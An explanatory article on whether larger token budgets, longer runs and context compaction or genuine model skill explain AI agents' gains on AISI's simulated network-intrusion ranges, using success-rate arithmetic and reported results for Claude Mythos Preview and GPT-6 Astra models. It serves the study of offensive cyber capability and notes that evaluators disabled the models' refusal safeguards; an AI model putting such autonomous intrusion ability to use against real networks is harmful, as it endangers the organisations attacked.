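# How much longer runs, context compaction and larger token budgets explain AI gains in network intrusion tests

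## What the intrusion tests measure and what a budget limits

Network intrusion tests put an AI agent, a language model that can run commands on a computer, inside a simulated network with planted weaknesses and record how far it gets. Governments and AI developers use them to judge whether a model could carry out a cyberattack with little human help. A prominent example is The Last Ones, which the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) built to resemble a company's internal network. No model finished it until April 2026, when Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview did so in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

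Both the models and the test conditions changed between the failures and the success. Language models read and write text in tokens, units of a few characters each, and evaluators cap how many an agent may use in one attempt, or run. AISI capped runs at 10 million tokens for two older models, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.7, and at 100 million for Mythos Preview. A longer run also takes more hours and needs software that summarises the agent's history so that the agent can keep going. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no model has finished the range on a budget below 30 million tokens, so Mythos Preview would also have failed under the older cap.

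Explanations of the gains differ in how much they credit the model. The gains may come from larger budgets and longer runs, from newer models being better at each piece of security work, or from their being better at planning, keeping track of findings and backing out of mistakes over a long run. Choosing among these explanations depends on what happens during a run and what a budget cap cuts off.

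### How a run proceeds

An agent consists of a model and a scaffold, the software that gives the model tools, returns their results and manages its memory. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle for OpenAI's coding agent, and agents in security tests work in broadly the same way. The scaffold assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of available tools and the task. The model replies with either a final answer or a tool call, which is a request to run a command. After a tool call, the scaffold runs the command, adds the request and its output to the end of the prompt, and sends the whole prompt to the model again. The cycle repeats until the model gives a final answer or the run reaches a limit. AISI's evaluation software counts each model reply as one turn.

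The model retains nothing between calls. At turn 200, it knows about turn 1 only because the scaffold sent turn 1 again. If the first prompt holds *a* tokens and every turn adds *d* more, the model reads *na* + *dn*(*n* − 1)/2 tokens over *n* turns, and the second term grows with the square of *n*. Bolin concedes the quadratic growth but explains that caching, which reuses computation for the unchanged part of the prompt, makes the work of running the model grow roughly linearly. Caching does not reduce the number of tokens read, and a cap on total tokens includes every re-reading.

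The prompt also can't grow forever, because each model has a context window, the most text it can take into account in one call, counting both what it reads and what it writes. The smallest window among the models that McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues tested for AISI in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) was 200,000 tokens. Problems can start before the window is full. Anthropic warns developers of "context rot", a decline in a model's recall of details as the window fills.

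### Context compaction

Agents usually work past the limit of the context window through context compaction, which replaces the earlier part of a run with a summary. *Compaction*, a manual page for AISI's open-source evaluation software, Inspect, describes the steps. Compaction starts when the prompt passes a threshold, by default 90 per cent of the window. If the agent has a tool for keeping notes, the scaffold first warns the model to save important decisions, discoveries, file locations and next steps to files. It then asks a model, normally the same one, to summarise the task, the current state, the important discoveries and what to do next. The standing instructions and the original task stay in the prompt, and the summary replaces everything after them. When the prompt fills again, the next summary builds on the last. McFadyen and colleagues set the threshold lower, at 130,000 tokens.

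Inspect can instead compact the context by deleting all but the three most recent tool outputs, or by dropping the oldest fifth of the messages. OpenAI and Anthropic also offer compaction as a service. Bolin notes that OpenAI's version returns an encrypted item as part of its output, so an evaluator cannot read what that item preserves.

All of these lose information, and deepset, which makes agent software, calls compaction "lossy" in its documentation. Files that the agent wrote and machines that it reached stay as they were in the simulated network, but the model's account of them shrinks. The summary may omit an approach that failed at turn 60, and the agent may then try it again at turn 300. A machine name or an odd line in a long output may look irrelevant when the model writes the summary but matter ten steps later. Because each summary builds on the one before, an early omission persists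 unless the agent kept a note or comes across the fact again.

### Which limit stops a run first

Inspect lets an evaluator cap clock time, working time (clock time minus waiting for shared resources), messages, turns, tokens and money. A run that reaches any of these limits ends early but is still scored, "nearly always" as incorrect, according to AISI's *Setting Limits*. Pass rates therefore don't distinguish an agent that ran out of budget from one that went wrong.

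Evaluators limit runs in different units. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a joint study with the security company Irregular, AISI capped its runs at 50 million tokens and Irregular capped its runs at 1,000 turns. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), a benchmark of simulated networks, gives its agents 500 rounds.

A hypothetical agent shows how the units convert. Its first prompt holds 10,000 tokens, and each turn adds 1,000, of which the model writes 300 and a tool returns 700. A turn takes 30 seconds. Compaction triggers at 130,000 tokens and cuts the prompt back to 20,000, so an average turn uses about 75,000 tokens, almost all of them in the prompt. At the example prices that AISI's manual lists for Claude Sonnet 5.5, with nearly all of the prompt cached, a turn costs about 1.3 cents. The table shows the point at which each limit alone would end the run.

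| Limit | Turns | Total tokens | Hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000-token window, no compaction | 190 | 20 million | 1.6 | $3 |
| 4 hours | 480 | 36 million | 4 | $6 |
| 50 million tokens | 667 | 50 million | 5.6 | $9 |
| 1,000 turns | 1,000 | 75 million | 8.3 | $13 |
| $20 | 1,540 | 115 million | 12.8 | $20 |

With all five limits in force, the run ends at turn 190 because the context window is full, with 60 per cent of the token budget unspent. With compaction on, the time limit ends the run instead. An evaluator who then doubles the token budget will see no change in the score, and may wrongly conclude that the model would not benefit from more tokens.

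Which tokens a budget counts and when the agent compacts its context matter as much as the size of the cap. Some tests count only output tokens, the ones the model writes. By turn 667 this agent has written 200,000 tokens and used 50 million in total, so the two ways of counting differ by a factor of 250. Raising the compaction threshold to 180,000 tokens increases the average prompt to about 100,000 tokens, and the same 50 million tokens then last only 500 turns.

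In practice, the conversion from turns to tokens is less regular. McFadyen and colleagues converted the turn caps of SWE-Bench Pro, a software engineering benchmark, using the number of tokens their own agents had consumed by each cap. Fifty turns came to about 473,000 tokens and 250 turns to about 16 million, so five times the turns took some 34 times the tokens. Re-reading a growing history would account for a factor of 25 at most, so later turns probably also added more text than earlier ones. For TerminalBench, a benchmark of command-line work, time limits of 10 minutes to 3.3 hours came to 1 million to 7.3 million tokens. Costs also vary widely. AISI's runs at the 50-million-token cap averaged about $10 and never reached $60, whereas Irregular's ranged from under $1 on easy challenges to nearly $100 on a few hard ones.

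Readers often cannot do the conversion because many sources leave out the limits. Of 61 published sources that McFadyen and colleagues checked for five benchmarks outside security, 42 gave no token budget and 57 gave no turn cap.

### Capture-the-flag tasks and cyber ranges

Capture-the-flag tasks are one of the two main kinds of test that security evaluators use. Each is a short, self-contained puzzle in which the agent finds a weakness in a target system and retrieves a hidden string, the flag, to prove success. AISI's suite covers skills such as cryptography and reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code), at four levels from technical non-expert to expert. The longest task takes a human expert an estimated 12 hours, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

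A cyber range is a simulated computer network in which the agent must link many steps to reach a goal. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) explains that the institute began building its own ranges because the public puzzles it had been adapting lacked realism and complexity and represented defensive monitoring poorly.

The Last Ones is a 32-step test in which an agent must extract sensitive data from a protected internal database. The steps are spread over 4 subnets (separate segments of the network) and about 20 machines, and AISI groups them into 9 milestones. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. The agent starts with access to the network, so the test doesn't measure whether it can break in. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* also lists active defenders, defensive tools and penalties for setting off alerts among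 the missing features. Success is therefore evidence about small, weakly defended networks, but little evidence about well-guarded ones. AISI records how many steps each run completes, but during the run the agent learns only whether it has finished the whole task. A run to the 100-million-token cap cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6.

Twenty hours over 32 steps averages less than 40 minutes a step, far less than the hardest puzzles in the capture-the-flag suite take. Some steps are still hard, but much of the difficulty must come from linking them together.

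### Per-step skill and the rest

Per-step security skill is the chance that a model completes a single security step when it tries. If we treat the range as 32 independent steps with one try at each, a model that succeeds 90 per cent of the time per step would finish 3 per cent of its runs, and a model at 99 per cent would finish 72 per cent. A much weaker model, at 50 per cent per try, would finish about 36 per cent of its runs if it could try each step up to five times, and 97 per cent if it could try up to ten times. On these assumptions, a larger budget can make up for much lower skill.

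The assumptions fail in two ways. If the model has no chance of completing a step, more tries will not help, and it cannot reach the steps that follow. Tries are also unlikely to be independent, because a model that misreads a problem once will probably misread it the same way again.

Retrying also takes abilities that have little to do with security. The agent has to notice that a step failed, remember what it already tried, and decide whether to persist or look elsewhere. Older models plateaued early and gained little from larger budgets. AISI and Irregular blamed weaknesses of this kind, such as poor tracking of the task's state, recovery from failures and long-range planning. Range results alone seldom show which ability was missing. When the Chinese model GLM-5.2 kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 up to step 11 of The Last Ones and then stalled, AISI could not tell whether the model lacked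 the skill for the next step or the capacity to sustain a long operation.

### Reading a capability curve

A capability curve plots a model's score against the token budget. McFadyen and colleagues score each run as zero until the token total at which it succeeds and as one from then on, then average over runs. Suppose five runs have a cap of 50 million tokens, and three of them succeed, at 2, 6 and 30 million. The curve is at 20 per cent from 2 million, 40 per cent from 6 million and 60 per cent from 30 million. An evaluator with a 10-million cap would have reported 40 per cent. One batch of long runs therefore gives the score at every smaller cap, provided the agent would have behaved the same way under that cap. This is doubtful when the agent knows its budget, and the prompt in *AgentCyberRange* gives the agent its budget and tells it to use as much of it as possible.

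The token axis is logarithmic, so the stretch from 1 to 10 million tokens is as wide as the stretch from 10 to 100 million. AISI found that each doubling of the budget added about the same number of percentage points, which gives a straight line on this axis. Although the line is straight, each further gain of the same size takes twice as many additional tokens as the last. At five points per doubling, going from 2.5 to 50 million tokens adds about 22 points, and the next five points take another 50 million.

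The end of the curve matters most, because if the score is still rising where the runs stop, the final score is a lower bound on what the model can do. McFadyen and colleagues measure the slope there by dividing the gain over the last doubling of tokens by log₁₀ 2, about 0.3, which gives points per tenfold increase in tokens. They treat a slope below one point as weak growth. A curve that climbs from 50 to 53 per cent over its last doubling has a slope of about 10 points.

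A curve that ends flat is harder to interpret. The model may have reached the limit of its ability or nearly finished the task. On The Last Ones, Claude Sonnet 4.5 levelled off near the bottom and a later version of Mythos Preview levelled off near the top. A turn cap or a timeout can also flatten a curve. For several models, AISI averaged 15 runs up to 10 million tokens but only 5 beyond that, so a kink at that point may come from the change in sample size.

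When a newer model's curve lies above an older one's, the improvement can come from reach (which tasks the model can solve at all), reliability (how often it solves them) or efficiency (how many tokens it needs). Better efficiency shifts the curve left. Better reach or reliability raises its right-hand end, and an average over tasks cannot separate the two, because a model scores 50 per cent whether it solves half the tasks every time or every task half the time.

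## The view that larger budgets and longer runs drove the gains

On one account, the agents of 2025 could already do more than their scores showed, but evaluators stopped them too soon. This view holds that scores rose largely because evaluators raised the limits on tokens and run length. The useful evidence comes from studies that keep the model the same and change only the budget, since comparing an old model under an old limit with a new model under a new limit cannot show which change raised the scores.

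### The early plateau

Evaluators had reason to keep budget caps low, because caps make tests affordable and comparable, and until late 2025 raising them seldom changed scores much. According to AISI's study with Irregular, many models stopped improving early in a run, so a larger budget mostly added cost.

Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*, measured such a plateau. Teams from the UK, the EU and Australia tested two open models, labelled E and F, on two public sets of security puzzles, Cybench (40 professional-level tasks) and the easier Intercode (79 tasks). Each model made ten attempts per task under a cap of 2.5 million tokens. The teams then doubled the cap, except for model F on Cybench. They also calculated scores at smaller caps, down to 10,000 tokens, from the same runs. Both models reached diminishing returns before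 1 million tokens. Model F passed a 50 per cent success rate on Intercode with only 125,000 tokens.

An agent that hits its token cap has not necessarily failed because of it. Model E ran out of tokens in about 81 per cent of its failed Cybench attempts, but doubling the cap barely raised its score. In 29 per cent of its runs, it made the same tool call with identical arguments at least three turns in a row, and in 55 per cent its written reasoning hardly changed from one turn to the next. Model F tended to give up long before the cap.

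### Raising the cap to 50 million tokens

In March 2026, AISI and Irregular published evidence that the old assumption had been breaking down since November 2025 for frontier models on security tasks. Each tested models released before and during November 2025 on part of its private test suite. AISI used capture-the-flag tasks, and Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* describes the company's Atomic Tasks similarly, as self-contained challenges that each test one foundational skill. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per run, 20 times its usual 2.5 million, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. AISI gave the agents a compaction tool, and Irregular did something similar.

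Older and newer models both solved more with larger budgets, but the older ones gained less, and the newer ones were still improving at the largest budgets. AISI and Irregular concluded that recent models could productively use 10 to 50 times the budget that evaluators typically allowed. Models solved about 8 per cent of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens, so an evaluator with a 10-million cap would have counted those tasks as unsolved.

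AISI uses an example to show how the steady gain per doubling of the token budget could affect a safety decision. A model scores 5 per cent at 2 million tokens and might reach 30 per cent at 50 million, a gain of about 5.4 points for each of 4.6 doublings. An evaluator who tested this model at the lower budget one year and the higher budget the next would see a sixfold improvement even though the model had not changed.

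The steady gain is plausibly due to the mix of task lengths in a suite, since each larger budget is enough for some of the longer tasks. AISI later found the fewest tokens that any agent, across 11 models, had needed for each of 78 capture-the-flag tasks. This minimum rose with the time a skilled human would take. The minimums are only the lowest observed so far, and AISI expects that they may fall as models improve.

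Other tests also found gains from larger budgets. McFadyen and colleagues analysed ten models released between April 2025 and April 2026 on 71 of AISI's capture-the-flag tasks, with five runs per task. All ten were still gaining at 50 million tokens. The study set a low threshold for continued growth, but the result includes models that predate November 2025. The plateau was therefore less complete for the leading closed models than for models E and F. Outside AISI, *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) reports that scores on Cybench rise with both money and tokens spent. But on BOTS v1, a benchmark of defensive security work, Claude Opus 4.8 reached the highest score at a lower cost, and runs that spent more did not necessarily do better.

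AISI says it cannot precisely separate the scaffold's contribution from the model's in the joint study. Models with the same type of scaffold gained different amounts, which suggests that the ability to use a large budget depends on the model. But the larger budgets came together with compaction, so the study doesn't show what either would have done alone.

The samples are also small. They show that scores rise with budget, but they are too small to estimate the true success rates precisely, and AISI warns that the curves and plateaus could shift with more runs. If a model solves a task within 10 million tokens one time in five, a set of five runs will include no early success about a third of the time. A single late success would then make the task appear to need the larger budget. On a suite of 71 tasks, 8 per cent is only five or six tasks, so a few such cases would matter.

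### Where extra budget bought little

The evidence that larger budgets improve agents is weaker in software engineering, even for models from the month to which AISI dates the change. If larger budgets improved every agent, the effect should appear there too.

OpenAI's *Building more with GPT‑5.1‑Codex‑Max* (2025) describes GPT-5.1-Codex-Max as the company's first model trained to work across several context windows through compaction. METR, a research organisation that measures how long a task AI agents can complete, gave the model 32 million tokens per attempt, the largest budget METR had used, but saw only modest gains beyond 5 million. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) reports a second test, which raised the budget for Claude Opus 4.5 from 8 million to 32 million tokens. In preliminary results, the length of task that the model could complete half the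 time barely changed.

McFadyen and colleagues found that going from about 16 million to 30 million tokens added 0.3 points on SWE-Bench Pro, and going from 7.3 million to 10 million added 1.3 points on TerminalBench. They describe both as showing little headroom, but the TerminalBench gain came from less than half a doubling in tokens. That is nearly three points per doubling, so TerminalBench scores were still rising.

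AISI suggests that extra compute helps most where an agent can check its own work. This fits HealthBench, a test of medical answers where every model levelled off within 16,000 tokens. It doesn't explain the results on SWE-Bench Pro, where agents write software and can usually run it to check it. McFadyen and colleagues stopped a run when the agent submitted essentially the same answer three times in a row. When the agents knew whether each answer was correct, 31 per cent of SWE-Bench Pro runs ended this way, and only 0.3 per cent used up their tokens. The agents in that 31 per cent had run out of new answers, so more tokens would have been of little use to them.

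*Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?* (2026) gives some evidence against the budget view. It compares ten agents on ten capture-the-flag security challenges, with three runs per agent on each challenge and partial credit for checkpoints. Average use ranged from 8.8 million tokens per run for Grok Code Fast 1 to 58.1 million for MiMo-V2 Flash, and the agents that used more did not reliably do better. However, these are different models, and a weak model may use many tokens because it is making little progress. Token use is therefore not a reliable measure of skill, but the study does not show whether any one of these agents would have done worse under a tighter cap.

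### From single challenges to a range

The joint study measured the 8 per cent and the steady gain per doubling across separate challenges, so these figures do not transfer to a cyber range, which is one long task. Separate challenges are also a weak test of whether an agent can use what it learned at one step in the next ten.

Useful work can take far more tokens than evaluators used to allow. No model has finished The Last Ones, a 32-step cyber range, on a budget below 30 million tokens. If each step took an equal share of 30 million, a cap of 10 million would end the run at about step 11. Of the five models that McFadyen and colleagues compared on the range, three were still completing more steps as they approached 100 million tokens.

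### The arithmetic of chained steps

Retries also help more in a range than in a single challenge. If a model succeeds at any given step 80 per cent of the time and gets one try per step, it completes 32 steps in a row with probability 0.8³², which is about 0.08 per cent, or once in some 1,260 runs. If the same model, with no more skill, gets up to three tries per step, its chance at each step rises to 1 − 0.2³, or 99.2 per cent, and its chance of completing all 32 rises to 0.992³², or about 77 per cent.

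| Tries allowed per step | Chance of completing one step | Chance of completing all 32 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 0.08% |
| 2 | 96% | 27% |
| 3 | 99.2% | 77% |
| 4 | 99.84% | 95% |

A successful run with up to three tries allowed per step uses about 39 tries on average, only seven more than the minimum. If we instead cap the total number of tries and let the agent use them wherever it needs them, the chance of finishing is 0.08 per cent with 32 tries, 13 per cent with 36, 59 per cent with 40 and 99 per cent with 48. An evaluator who raised the cap from 32 to 48 would see the same model go from almost never finishing to almost always finishing, and could easily mistake this for a large gain in skill.

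If a model has no chance of completing a step, a larger budget won't get it past that step, no matter how many more tries the budget allows. A larger budget would still raise the average number of steps completed, but only up to the step before that one.

An agent with a 1 per cent chance of completing a step on each try has even odds of completing it within 69 tries and a 90 per cent chance within 230. An evaluator who watches 50 failed tries cannot tell whether the step is unlikely or impossible, because an agent with a 1 per cent chance fails 50 times in a row about 60 per cent of the time. The budget view of the ranges depends heavily on this distinction, because larger budgets could have taken the models of 2025 through unlikely steps, but only a better model could have completed steps that were impossible for them.

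### When retries stop helping

The 77 per cent figure is based on the assumptions that each try is independent of the last, that the agent notices when a step has failed, and that a failed try does no lasting damage. Small departures from them change the result a great deal.

The 77 per cent chance of completing the range assumes that each try at a step is independent of earlier ones. If the first try still succeeds 80 per cent of the time but each try after a failure succeeds only 20 per cent of the time, that chance falls to about 1 per cent with up to three tries per step. Model E's repeated tool calls are an extreme case of this dependence, since an identical call that has just failed will usually fail again.

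Unnoticed errors limit how often the agent can succeed, however large its budget. If *r* is the chance that the agent can recover after a failed try, and it can try as often as it likes, its chance of completing a step is 0.8 / (1 − 0.2*r*). If the agent notices only half of its failures, *r* is 0.5, and it finishes the range at most 2.3 per cent of the time. If it notices 95 per cent, the limit rises to 67 per cent. The formula also applies to lasting damage. If one failed try in 20 ruins the run, for instance by crashing a machine that the agent needs, the limit is again 67 per cent.

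METR saw both kinds of failure when it ran Claude Opus 4.5 on software tasks. In one run, the model made a four-step plan, realised at the last step that its solution was poor, and submitted it anyway instead of going back. In several runs of another task, which limited how many times it could query a function, it used up most of its queries with an automated script that did not print the results, so it learned nothing from them. Such mistakes do less harm in The Last Ones, which has no active defenders. On a real network, an attacker may lose access after a failed try, so retries probably help less there than in the range.

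An evaluator can also spend a larger budget on fresh runs. A restart clears away unnoticed errors and broken machines and gives the agent a better chance of taking a different approach. On single challenges, this can help even weak models. Seah and colleagues found that model F had both successes and failures on 45 of the 79 Intercode tasks, and model E on 39. In *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher*, the blogger joelbkr argues more generally that the performance of a single attempt typically levels off, and that a larger number of shorter, independent attempts can match it.

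Restarts help much less in a chain because each one discards the completed steps. Ten fresh runs with one try per step would give the 80-per-cent model a 0.8 per cent chance of finishing the range at least once, compared with 77 per cent for one run with up to three tries per step. In this example, the length of the run matters more than the total number of tokens.

McFadyen and colleagues compared one long run with ten shorter runs on the same total budget, using tasks outside security. They counted a task as solved if any of the ten runs succeeded. On TerminalBench, splitting the budget raised the success rate from 66 to 72 per cent, but the ten short runs overtook the long run only when the total budget reached 5 to 10 million tokens. Newer models gained less from the split than older ones. On FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus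 4.6 all did better with one long run.

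## The view that the models became better at the security work

AISI compared older and newer models under the same token caps, 2.5 million on capture-the-flag tasks and 100 million on a cyber range, and the newer models got much further on both. If larger budgets had produced most of the gains, the older and newer models should have done about equally well. The equal caps rule out budget size as the explanation for this gap, but the newer models could have got further by succeeding more often at each step, using fewer tokens per step, or managing long runs better.

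### Capture-the-flag tasks under a constant cap

AISI tracks progress on its capture-the-flag tasks with a time horizon, which is the length of task that a model completes with an 80 per cent success rate. Task length is the time a human expert would need. AISI gives every model a simple scaffold and 2.5 million tokens per task so that results from different dates are comparable. Under these conditions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a time horizon of 16 minutes.

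In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 it had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months, and Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then went well beyond both trends. Six tasks in the suite take an expert more than eight hours. With the cap still at 2.5 million tokens, Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 solved five on every attempt. Once AISI removed the cap, GPT-5.5 also solved the sixth every time.

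A larger budget cannot have produced this rise, and compaction probably did not either. The hypothetical agent described earlier, whose prompt grows by 1,000 tokens a turn, would use up 2.5 million tokens in about 60 turns. Its prompt would then hold about 70,000 tokens, well below the 130,000 at which McFadyen and colleagues had their agents compact. An agent also has little to forget or lose track of in 60 turns. Most of the rise therefore probably came from better security work, or from doing the same work in fewer tokens.

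The speed of the rise is less certain than its direction. AISI timed human experts on just over a third of the tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest. It has only a few timings for the six longest tasks. The estimated doubling time before Mythos Preview ranges from 4.1 to 5.0 months, depending on which single model is left out. The newest models solve nearly everything in the suite, so AISI cannot tell how long a task they could handle. These uncertainties don't affect the success rates, which don't depend on how long a human would take.

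Other figures don't separate the effect of better models from that of larger token budgets. AISI reports that Mythos Preview solved 73 per cent of expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. The runs used up to 50 million tokens, so part of the gain may come from the larger budget.

### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

AISI gave Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview ten runs each at The Last Ones, with a cap of 100 million tokens. Opus 4.6 averaged 16 of the 32 steps and never finished. Mythos Preview averaged 22 and finished three times. Those three runs contributed 96 of its roughly 220 steps, but they do not account for the whole lead. Its seven unfinished runs averaged about 18 steps, slightly more than Opus 4.6 averaged across all ten of its runs.

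AISI later tested a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview, a version saved later in the model's development. It finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 runs, compared with 3 of 10 for GPT-5.5. The newer checkpoint was also the first model to finish Cooling Tower, AISI's other range at the time, finishing in 3 of 10 runs. Cooling Tower simulates an attack on operational technology, the systems that control industrial equipment. The earlier checkpoint had failed there, but it got stuck in the ordinary IT part of the network, so its failure is weak evidence of how well it could attack industrial systems.

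The table gives the number of finished runs and a 95 per cent confidence interval, which is roughly the range of true success rates consistent with that number.

| Model | Range | Runs finished | True success rate could be |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | The Last Ones | 0 of 10 | 0–31% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, earlier checkpoint | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
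| Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 | 26–88% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |

Ten runs are too few to show that the newer checkpoint is twice as reliable as the earlier one. If both had the same true success rate, a gap of three or more finishes would still appear in about 37 per cent of comparisons of this size. It takes about 40 runs of each model to distinguish a 30 per cent success rate from a 60 per cent one with reasonable confidence. The Cooling Tower result is in the same direction as the rise from three to six, which makes a real improvement more likely, but the two results together are still only suggestive.

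The evidence for a gap between Opus 4.6 and the newer checkpoint is stronger. Opus 4.6 had no finishes and the newer checkpoint had six, and chance alone would produce a gap that wide only about 1 per cent of the time. In April, AISI could compare Opus 4.6 only with the earlier checkpoint, which had three finishes, and chance would produce that gap about 21 per cent of the time. The case that the earlier checkpoint was better than Opus 4.6 therefore rests more on the average number of steps than on the three finishes.

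AISI concludes from the two checkpoints that capability can jump without the release of a new model. If a developer releases a later checkpoint than the one an evaluator tested, the two may have quite different abilities, even under the same name and the same cap.

### What an equal cap rules out

Under a fixed cap, a modest rise in per-step skill can take a model from rarely finishing a range to usually finishing it. The table below compares the earlier 80-per-cent model with one that succeeds 90 per cent of the time per step, on the simplified 32-step range with a cap on total tries.

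| Total tries allowed | Finishes at 80% per step | Finishes at 90% per step |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.08% | 3% |
| 36 | 13% | 71% |
| 40 | 59% | 98% |
| 48 | 99% | nearly 100% |

The better model finishes more than five times as often with 36 tries, but the two are indistinguishable with 48. A comparison at one cap therefore measures the gap only at that cap. If Opus 4.6 could complete every step of The Last Ones but did so less reliably than Mythos Preview, a larger budget would let it catch up. If some step was impossible for it, extra tokens would widen the gap, because AISI found that Mythos Preview was still improving at 100 million tokens.

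Two models with the same budget and per-step skill can also finish very different shares of their runs if one detects more of its own failures. An evaluator who saw only the number of finished runs would probably credit that model with better security skill, when the difference came from checking its work.

Mythos Preview was also better at single challenges under the 2.5-million cap, which probably explains some of its lead on The Last Ones. AISI has not measured how much, and its range results alone are not enough to determine this.

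A cap of 100 million tokens may also cover more text for one model than for another, because each developer's models split text into tokens differently. This effect is small next to the difference between 16 steps and 22.

### Zero Energy

In its April report on Mythos Preview, AISI warned that ranges without defences would soon be too easy to be useful for comparing the strongest models. It then built Zero Energy, a range that simulates the network of a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, AISI worked with SpecterOps, a US security company, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the security architecture. The network has separate corporate, management and research sections. Its defences include automated protection software, a dedicated workstation for administrators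 and signed or encrypted internal traffic.

AISI deliberately built a route through The Last Ones but not through Zero Energy. Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido* reports that the NCSC found no complete path to the goal when it reviewed the design. The agent starts with network access but no login details. AISI tells it to obtain an administrator credential for the research section and gives it no hints.

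AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the range, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. On 1 December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that the two OpenAI models had solved it in every completed run. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July, had failed every attempt. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra solved the range in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 completed runs, with a twelfth cut short by an infrastructure fault.

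GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra both succeeded in every completed run, so the success counts don't show a difference between them. The newer model's measured advantage is efficiency. Its median run took 15.4 hours, used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168, while the medians for GPT-6 Astra were 42.6 hours and $429.

The token figures support the view that skill mattered more than budget. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy would have fitted within the 100-million-token cap that AISI used for The Last Ones, a range that is meant to be much easier. Engadget reports that the fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. At the median run's average price and speed, it would have used between 22 and 25 million tokens, fewer than any model has needed to finish The Last Ones. A larger budget cannot explain why a model finished a harder range with fewer tokens, although Zero Energy may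 have needed fewer steps, partly because of a mistake in its set-up.

#### Original research during the runs

According to Help Net Security's account of the technical report, the models treated the range as a research problem. They formed hypotheses about how the defended systems worked, designed experiments to test them, and combined what they learned from different systems. They also built or repaired their own tools. The work drew on several specialist fields, including cryptography and operating system internals. AISI had seen nothing like this on its earlier ranges and takes it as a sign of stronger autonomous problem-solving.

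This behaviour matters because an older model may have no chance of completing a step that requires a new technique, however many tries it gets. If the Astra models succeeded by working out such techniques, a larger budget would not have taken their predecessors as far.

The comparison with earlier ranges is weaker evidence than it seems. AISI planted a route through The Last Ones, so an agent could succeed there by finding weaknesses left for it, with little research. The new behaviour could therefore come partly from the new range. The best test would be to examine what GPT-5.6 Sol did on Zero Energy. If Sol formed similar hypotheses but ran out of tokens before testing them, its failure would fit the budget view. If it never formed them, or formed them and drew the wrong conclusions, the difference would be skill.

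#### Limits of the test

AISI switched off the safeguards that normally make the models refuse this kind of work, so the results don't show what a member of the public could do with the models. The network had automated protection but no security staff, human or AI, to notice an intrusion and respond. AISI also turned off one of Windows' built-in protections because it did not work well in the simulation, and the machines had no security updates from September 2026 or later. The network was small, with no cloud services and no real users.

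A misconfigured router also gave the agents more initial access to internal systems than AISI had intended. The agents still had no login details, but they did not have to break in from outside, so the results provide little evidence of whether they could have. Mathur reports that AISI will isolate the network better in the next version and test agents starting both outside and inside it.

These limits matter a great deal for judging what the models could do to a real company, but less for comparing the models, because the lack of defenders and the head start make the range easier for all of them. GPT-5.6 Sol failed despite these advantages, provided that AISI tested it on the same version of the range. The tests may also understate what the models can do, since AISI says that better scaffolds, larger budgets or a human steering the agent could all improve the results.

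### GPT-5.6 Sol's budget and scaffold

The contrast between Sol and the Astra models is the sharpest in any of AISI's range tests, but it is evidence of greater skill only if Sol had a comparable token budget and scaffold. According to the abstract of AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), AISI tested all three models on Zero Energy with safeguards disabled. Neither the abstract nor Help Net Security's account of the technical report gives Sol's token budget, scaffold or number of runs. AISI may well have used the same set-up for all three, since it presents the results side by side, but neither source confirms this.

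The number of runs matters least. If Sol had only three runs and the same true success rate as GPT-6.2 Astra, the chance that all three failures in the 15 runs would be Sol's is 1 in 455. Even a few failed attempts are therefore enough to show that the two models performed differently under AISI's conditions.

The budget matters more because GPT-6 Astra's runs were long. Its median cost of $429 corresponds to about 187 million tokens if its tokens cost as much on average as GPT-6.2 Astra's. This estimate is rough because the two models' prices may differ, but it is nearly twice the 100-million-token cap on The Last Ones. By this estimate, that cap would have cut off GPT-6 Astra in most of the runs it went on to complete. If Sol had worked under such a cap, AISI could not know whether Sol would have succeeded with more tokens. A time limit could have had the same effect, since half of GPT-6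 Astra's runs lasted longer than 42 hours.

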